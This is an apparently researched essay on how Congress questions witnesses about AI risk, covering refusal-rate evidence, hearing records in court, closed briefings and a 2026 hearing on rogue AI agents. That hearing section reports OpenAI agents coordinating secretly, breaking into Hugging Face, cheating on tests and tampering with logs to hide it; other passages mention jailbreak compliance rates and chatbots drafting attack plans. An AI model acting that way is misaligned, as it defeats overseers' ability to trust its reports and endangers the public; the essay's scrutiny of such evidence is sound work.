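The numbers support the comparison between the companies. If all three models were equally likely to refuse, a gap this wide would occur by chance only about one to three times in 100. But the numbers don't fit the statement that Claude consistently refuses, because the Claude models failed to refuse about half the time. Perhaps Clark's testimony concerned other questions with more obviously malicious wording. Anthropic also runs separate filters on some of its models, and Clark didn't explain whether the count included anything the filters blocked. Still, the table would have surprised a committee member who had heard only the contrast between a reckless Chinese model and a safe American one.

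The numbers are also for a different model. Stevens asked about the original R1, and Clark wrote only that it "rarely refused" dangerous questions, without giving a count.

Clark's most important sentence was the qualification that Anthropic had found DeepSeek's R1 models did not have capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, not how useful its answers are, and a model that gives a would-be attacker wrong or useless instructions isn't much of a threat. So on Anthropic's own evidence, the answer to Stevens's question about urgency was something like "not very urgent yet, but the next model may be worse", though Clark didn't put it that way. He then recommended keeping advanced chips from DeepSeek and strengthening the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.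 Three questions later, he described the model as freely answering questions about biological weapons production, without repeating the qualification.

The answer also omits how many times Anthropic asked each question, who decided what counted as a refusal, and whether the replies were accurate. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the questions, but it could have safely published these other details. Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and the export controls Clark recommended would slow DeepSeek down. That would have been a good reason for Stevens to ask who else had checked the figures, though it doesn't make them wrong.

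About three weeks after Clark sent his answers, CAISI published an evaluation based on similar tests. When testers used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI used different questions from Anthropic's, but its result supports the same conclusion.

Even with these gaps, Clark's answer is better than anything Altman sent. He gave a count, a comparison and a finding that went against his own side's case, which is enough detail for a reader to challenge. Stevens deserves some of the credit, since she asked about a particular test of a particular model. Her question would have been better if she had also asked for the number of prompts and the refusal rate for each model, because a reply about R1-0528 alone would then have been obviously incomplete.

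### What nobody asked in July 2023

The hearing of July 25, 2023 produced the most specific warning about biological weapons but, as far as the printed record shows, no written questions about it. Blumenthal told the witnesses that colleagues might send some and added, "I may have some, too." But the contents list of the Senate Judiciary Committee's record has no entries for questions or answers, although the list for May has both. The committee's web page for the hearing offers only the three written statements and the published record. This doesn't prove that nobody sent questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had offered private briefings, and a senator may have asked privately, but the public would have learned nothing from that exchange.

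At least one follow-up answer seems to be missing. Hawley asked Amodei how large a stake Google had in Anthropic. Amodei said he suspected it was "low double digits" but "would need to follow up". He agreed that press reports of $300 million for at least 10% sounded broadly correct, but the record doesn't contain the exact figure.

Blumenthal also thought he recalled Amodei telling him privately that another company had used graduate students to test its model for biological dangers, while Anthropic had used leading experts. Amodei said he didn't want to call out any company, and Blumenthal didn't press him. Blumenthal could have followed up this lead about a possible safety failure at a major AI developer by writing to the other developers and asking each one who tested its models and what qualifications the testers had.

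The biggest omissions from the written questions were requests for the details missing from Amodei's study of biological risks and for the calculations behind Yoshua Bengio's claim that regulation could cut the danger from rogue AI a hundredfold. Both men would probably have answered, since they were trying to persuade Congress to act and had nothing obvious to gain by refusing.

### Three questions worth sending

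A member who wants to know what supports a warning about AI doesn't need technical training to ask, only fairly careful wording. The first of these questions is for a witness who cites a test:

> "You testified that your tests showed [the result]. For each model you tested, including unreleased ones, please give its name and version, the test date, the number of questions or tasks, how you scored them and the score. Please also give the score for people who did the same tasks with only an ordinary search engine. If publishing part of this would be dangerous, send that part to the committee in confidence and say in your public answer what you left out."

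The comparison with a search engine shows how much danger the AI adds. The last sentence lets a witness withhold a list of pathogens but still give the number of people in the study.

The second question is for a witness who makes a forecast:

> "You testified that AI could cause [the harm]. By what date could this happen, and with what probability? Please list the steps from what AI can do today to that harm, and mark the one you are least sure of. What events in the next 12 months would lead you to lower your estimate?"

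A witness who can't give a probability can still set out the steps of the argument, and outside experts can examine each one separately. The committee also benefits from knowing when a witness can't think of anything that would lower their estimate.

The third question suits nearly any claim based on private information:

> "Who outside your organization has seen the raw results or repeated the work? Please name them, state who paid them, and attach whatever they wrote, including criticism. What is the strongest evidence you know of against your claim?"

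If the witness answers "nobody" to the first part, the committee knows it has only the company's word. If the witness gives names, staff can call those people, which takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on the witness's cooperation. The last part depends more on the witness's honesty than the others do, and a cynical witness will offer something trivial. It still seems worth asking, because Clark volunteered contrary evidence when he reported his finding that R1 posed no materially new risk.

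## How the published record is used later

Lawmakers can quote a published hearing record back to a witness years later, and judges may consult it if someone challenges a law that resulted from the hearing. Closed meetings leave much less of a record for outsiders to use.

### Quoting Altman back to himself

On August 8, 2024, two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, wrote to Sam Altman about a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of how OpenAI behaved. The letter (Senator Warren's office, 2024) quotes his written statement from May 2023, which called it "vital" that AI companies meet safety requirements, including testing before release.

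Warren and Trahan contrasted this with several press reports. In 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved the model, though Microsoft at first denied doing so. A former employee had described safety work being rushed to meet launch dates. Under OpenAI's contracts, departing staff had also risked losing their vested equity if they ever criticized the company, a practice OpenAI had since promised to end.

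The comparison is weaker than it looks because the sentence they quoted was an opinion about what companies should do. Later conduct can make such an opinion look hypocritical without making it false. The test in India also took place before Altman testified, so it didn't break a promise he made to the Senate. They could instead have quoted his sworn claim that OpenAI brings in outside experts before releasing any new system. That was a statement of fact, although OpenAI could have replied that a trial by Microsoft wasn't a release.

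Warren and Trahan asked better questions in their letter. They requested the number of reports OpenAI's anonymous hotline had received, every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and the level of capability at which the company's Deployment Safety Board reviewed a model. Altman's written answers of June 2023 described what seems to be the same board but gave no threshold, so lawmakers were still asking for one more than a year later. The letter also listed private interests that no congressional form would have shown, such as Altman's 7.6% stake in Reddit, which gained $69 million when Reddit announced a deal with OpenAI.

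The two members of Congress gave Altman two weeks to answer their letter. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a reply, and it had no legal duty to send one because the letter was not a subpoena.

Official transcripts can also show that a witness has changed position. In May 2023 Altman suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for powerful models. In May 2025 Ted Cruz asked him how harmful a "heavy-handed" system of prior approval would be, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind, or he may think a light licence differs from the system Cruz described. Any senator with both transcripts can ask him which it is and what evidence persuaded him.

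### How testimony gets into law

When a House committee sends a bill to the floor, its written report has to list related hearings and name at least one that the committee used to develop or consider the bill. The committee doesn't have to state whether the witnesses were right. Committees often quote helpful testimony when they explain why a bill is needed, and Congress sometimes writes factual findings into law. A witness's guess can therefore be repeated in a committee report and then in a statute's findings, gaining authority each time, without anybody checking it.

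Congress's findings can matter in court. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, and forecast in the law that without such a rule the economic viability of free local television would be "seriously jeopardized". Cable companies sued, arguing that the rule violated their freedom of speech.

The Supreme Court considered the law twice, in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC*. In a part of the 1994 opinion that only four justices joined, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that courts owe "substantial deference" to Congress's predictions. But judges must still check that Congress drew reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, which roughly means enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach the same conclusion. The case then went back to a lower court, where the two sides spent 18 months gathering more evidence.

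In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. Kennedy wrote that the Court had to decide only whether Congress's conclusion was reasonable and had enough support in the record before Congress, not whether it was objectively correct. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the dissenters, thought the majority had deferred too much to Congress.

The Court applied the same approach to a newer technology in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the US unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The government feared that China would use the app to collect data on Americans. TikTok objected that nobody had shown China doing this. The justices unanimously upheld the law and found that Congress could reasonably infer that China might do so in the future. They relied partly on a House committee's report.

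The Court ruled for the government based on the public record and did not consider the classified evidence the government had filed, a choice Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion. Secret evidence may have persuaded members of the House committee, who had heard from security officials in a closed session just before they voted 50–0 for the bill.

An AI law might face a similar challenge. Suppose Congress banned companies from publishing the files that let anyone run their most powerful models. A company could argue that software is a form of speech, and the government would have to show why Congress expected harm. Test results in a hearing record would help the government more than a witness's statement that the risk is "substantial". However, the TikTok case suggests courts may accept fairly cautious inferences when national security is at stake.

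Judges don't always defer. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on one abortion procedure but noted that some of Congress's findings were wrong. Congress had stated that no medical school taught the procedure, but evidence at trial showed that some did. Kennedy, again writing for the majority, said that "uncritical deference" would be inappropriate. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court refused to apply the *Turner* approach to a California law on selling violent video games to children, because the law restricted speech based on its content and needed much stronger proof of harm.

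At the other extreme, Congress hardly needs evidence for ordinary business regulation. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Court said that such a law can rest on "rational speculation" without any data. A simple safety audit requirement for AI companies would probably survive a court challenge even if no witness had given Congress facts to support it. Testimony therefore matters most in court when a law burdens a constitutional right but doesn't trigger the strictest review. Even then, a court that upholds the law is not ruling that the forecast behind it is true.

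### Measuring what witnesses contribute

Political scientists have tried to measure how much information witnesses give Congress. The largest study, *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023) by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, covers 74,082 committee hearings from 1960 to 2018 and the 755,540 witnesses who appeared, about ten per hearing. It records what kind of organization each witness came from and measures how much analytical information the text of their testimony contains.

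Ban, Park and You found that some kinds of witnesses gave more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which outsiders they chose. When witnesses on an AI panel seem to agree, that may partly reflect what the chair hoped to hear.

Their measure can't show whether testimony is true. A witness who reasons carefully from an invented statistic could score as well as a witness who uses a real one. Two witnesses could give equally analytical arguments for opposite conclusions about human extinction, and at least one would be wrong. A witness who honestly answers "nobody knows" would add little to the score, although that may be the most useful answer the committee hears. The data also end in 2018, before nearly all of the testimony about catastrophic risk from AI.

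Members' own speeches also affect how much a committee learns. In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park used 12,820 House hearing transcripts to measure how much members sent political messages instead of seeking information. Members with less power over legislation tended to do this more, such as those in the minority when one party controlled both Congress and the White House. This may help explain why some senators prefer to meet experts without cameras, though Park didn't compare public hearings with private ones.

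### Forums and briefings behind closed doors

From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine AI Insight Forums, where senators listened to technology executives, researchers and campaigners. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg came to the first. Schumer's office published written statements from many participants, but reporters couldn't attend and there is no public transcript. Readers can see what a participant planned to argue but not how anyone answered it. That is a loss for the December forum on "doomsday scenarios", where answers to follow-up questions would have been more useful than the prepared statements.

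The available accounts of the discussions come mostly from people who were there. Fortune (2023) quoted Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped run the forums, as saying he was surprised by how little the senators disagreed about the role of government. Mike Capps, the head of an AI company called Howso, attended the seventh forum and saw the panelists argue, but not the senators. A transcript would have shown what the panelists disagreed about and who had the better evidence, which is what an outsider would most like to know.

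No committee took testimony at these forums, and they produced no hearing record, but news reports sometimes make them sound more formal than they were. Fortune called one of them a "hearing". The Washington Examiner's *Organizer of AI 'pause' letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough* said Schumer had asked the 23 experts at the second forum to "testify". One of those experts was Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human existence.

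In their letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan could quote his hearing statement from the Senate's own copy. They also mentioned that he had taken part in Schumer's forums, but cited a *Wired* article for that.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who wants to pause AI development, organized a smaller private meeting in 2026. At a panel in April, he had complained that there was "no serious discussion" in the Senate of the extinction threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. All four panelists agreed that prominent warnings were not overstated, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. A sceptic might have asked what that estimate was based on.

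Sanders invited senators of both parties to a private briefing on September 16, from 4 to 5 p.m. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, named the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was one of the independent researchers who had investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, pointed out that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Common Dreams called this event a "hearing" too.

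The briefing did take place. *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (Fourlis, 2026), a Greek news report, describes Hinton attending a closed meeting at the Capitol that day and warning afterwards that perhaps a year was left to set limits on AI. *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) also refers to a bipartisan Senate briefing. The public therefore has Hinton's deadline, but no official transcript showing how he defended it or whether any senator disputed it.

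### Candour and its price

Private meetings have advantages. A senator who doesn't know what a language model is can ask without the risk of being mocked in a video clip. An engineer can describe a security weakness that a company hasn't fixed yet. Dario Amodei offered senators private briefings on biological risks in 2023 for much the same reason. An expert may also find it easier to say "I'm only guessing" when no reporter is listening.

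People can exaggerate more safely in private. Outside experts can't correct a claim they never hear, and nobody can later compare a forecast with events if its wording is lost. Prosecutors would struggle to show that a lie at an informal briefing fell within the limited scope of the law against false statements to Congress. If a law depends on what senators learned at such a briefing, its defenders may need other evidence in court.

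Some evidence on how a published record affects discussion comes from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Until 1993, most of its members didn't know that the Fed was keeping transcripts of their meetings. The Fed then began publishing the transcripts, each about five years after the meeting. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, found evidence that after this change members prepared more thoroughly but also became more inclined to conform. On the paper's measure of members' influence on the discussion, the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from conformity.

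The study looked at central bankers rather than senators, and a five-year delay is long in politics, but it suggests that a delayed record could keep much of the benefit. Senate committees already have a suitable procedure. A committee can vote to close a hearing for certain reasons, including national security, but must still keep a transcript or recording unless a majority votes not to. No such rule covers a briefing that one senator arranges. A committee could hear the dangerous details of a biology test in closed session, then release the transcript when it is safe.

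### The hearing on rogue AI agents

On September 30, 2026, Josh Hawley chaired a public Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). According to a photo caption in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the witnesses were sworn in.

The witnesses had an advantage over those of 2023 because they could describe an actual incident. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and had investigated the break-in, said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Liu, Painter testified that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He said the agents had found ways to cheat on their tests, then spent days trying to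 hide the cheating, in part by interfering with logs.

Somebody with the logs can check these claims. Painter could report how many AI agents had been observed secretly working together against their developers' wishes, while a witness who warned of this in 2023 had to argue that it could happen.

The incident doesn't establish how likely AI is to kill large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The witnesses still relied on forecasts for that. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, said leading laboratories could fully automate AI research within two years. He called recent incidents "warning shots" and said next time "we may not be so lucky". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described companies putting AI systems in charge of building later ones. Both men may be right, but the Hugging Face figures don't give a date or a probability for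 either prediction.

Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, got one of the most useful answers when he asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways that people couldn't clearly understand. Hobbhahn replied, "Minus 12 months." Researchers studying an OpenAI model the previous year had already seen reasoning that was partly not in English and not fully understandable. Gallego had asked for a forecast, but Hobbhahn answered with a past finding, which Gallego's staff could ask to see.

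Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial security firm Dragos, gave a more measured account, saying that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was making attacks faster and easier. His example was a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system pointed an attacker to the network that runs the equipment and quickly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The case is evidence both that AI helps attackers and that a basic precaution can still stop them.

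Much of the senators' debate concerned China. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, predicted that China would not pause if America did. Gallego doubted that a government so strict about the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. These were also forecasts, but senators make them without taking the oath that witnesses take.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies may never report many incidents. A record built from documented cases will understate the problem if the companies decide which cases to document.

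### When a committee can make someone attend

The obvious missing witness was Altman, who Hawley said had declined an invitation. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation arrived on the Friday, five days before the hearing, which is short notice for a chief executive. It also said it had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. Those meetings may have been informative, but they left no public transcript to compare with Painter's testimony.

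Senate rules let committees and subcommittees subpoena witnesses on subjects within their jurisdiction. Each committee's rules determine who must approve a subpoena, often either the chair with the senior minority member's agreement or a majority of members. The inquiry must serve a valid legislative purpose. Hawley was planning a bill on whether AI companies should pay for damage their agents cause, and an inquiry into that question would very likely qualify.

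The threat of compulsion often gets witnesses to testify. The Senate Judiciary Committee subpoenaed the chief executives of Discord, Snap and X for a hearing on child safety. Discord and X at first refused to accept the subpoenas, and the committee turned to US marshals to deliver them. All three executives testified in January 2024.

If a witness still refuses, the Senate can ask the Justice Department to prosecute for contempt of Congress, which carries up to a year in prison. It can also ask a court to order the witness to comply, but this is slow. In October 2015 another Homeland Security subcommittee subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified advertising site Backpage, in an inquiry into sex trafficking. He skipped a hearing that November. The Senate voted 96–0 to sue for the company's documents, and a judge ordered him to comply in August 2016. Ferrer appeared in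 January 2017 and invoked his right not to incriminate himself.

A subpoena for Altman could have ended much the same way, since OpenAI already faced a lawsuit over the incident. The subcommittee might have learned more by subpoenaing the agents' logs.

### Tests before testimony

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of the Senate from January. Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who will chair the Homeland Security Committee, has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that Hassan had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to find out how people could misuse AI products that anyone can buy.

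GAO investigators secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. Two of the chatbots produced plans for building and detonating a bomb to cause mass casualties, and the other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid with drones or firearms. Each took less than 12 hours. One plan recommended a date and time because public events would draw large crowds.

Hassan concluded that without action by Congress, a major attack planned with AI was a question of "when — not if". The tests show that the products would help with planning, but they don't prove that conclusion, because a terrorist would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the plan without being caught. Members should also ask how much of the same information an ordinary search would have provided in 12 hours.

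A committee that commissions tests before a hearing starts with better evidence than one that waits for witnesses to bring their own. GAO doesn't sell AI models, and its report includes responses from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. The companies largely said they were still improving their safeguards. In January, senators could ask each company to repeat GAO's tests on its current model and file the results in the hearing record.
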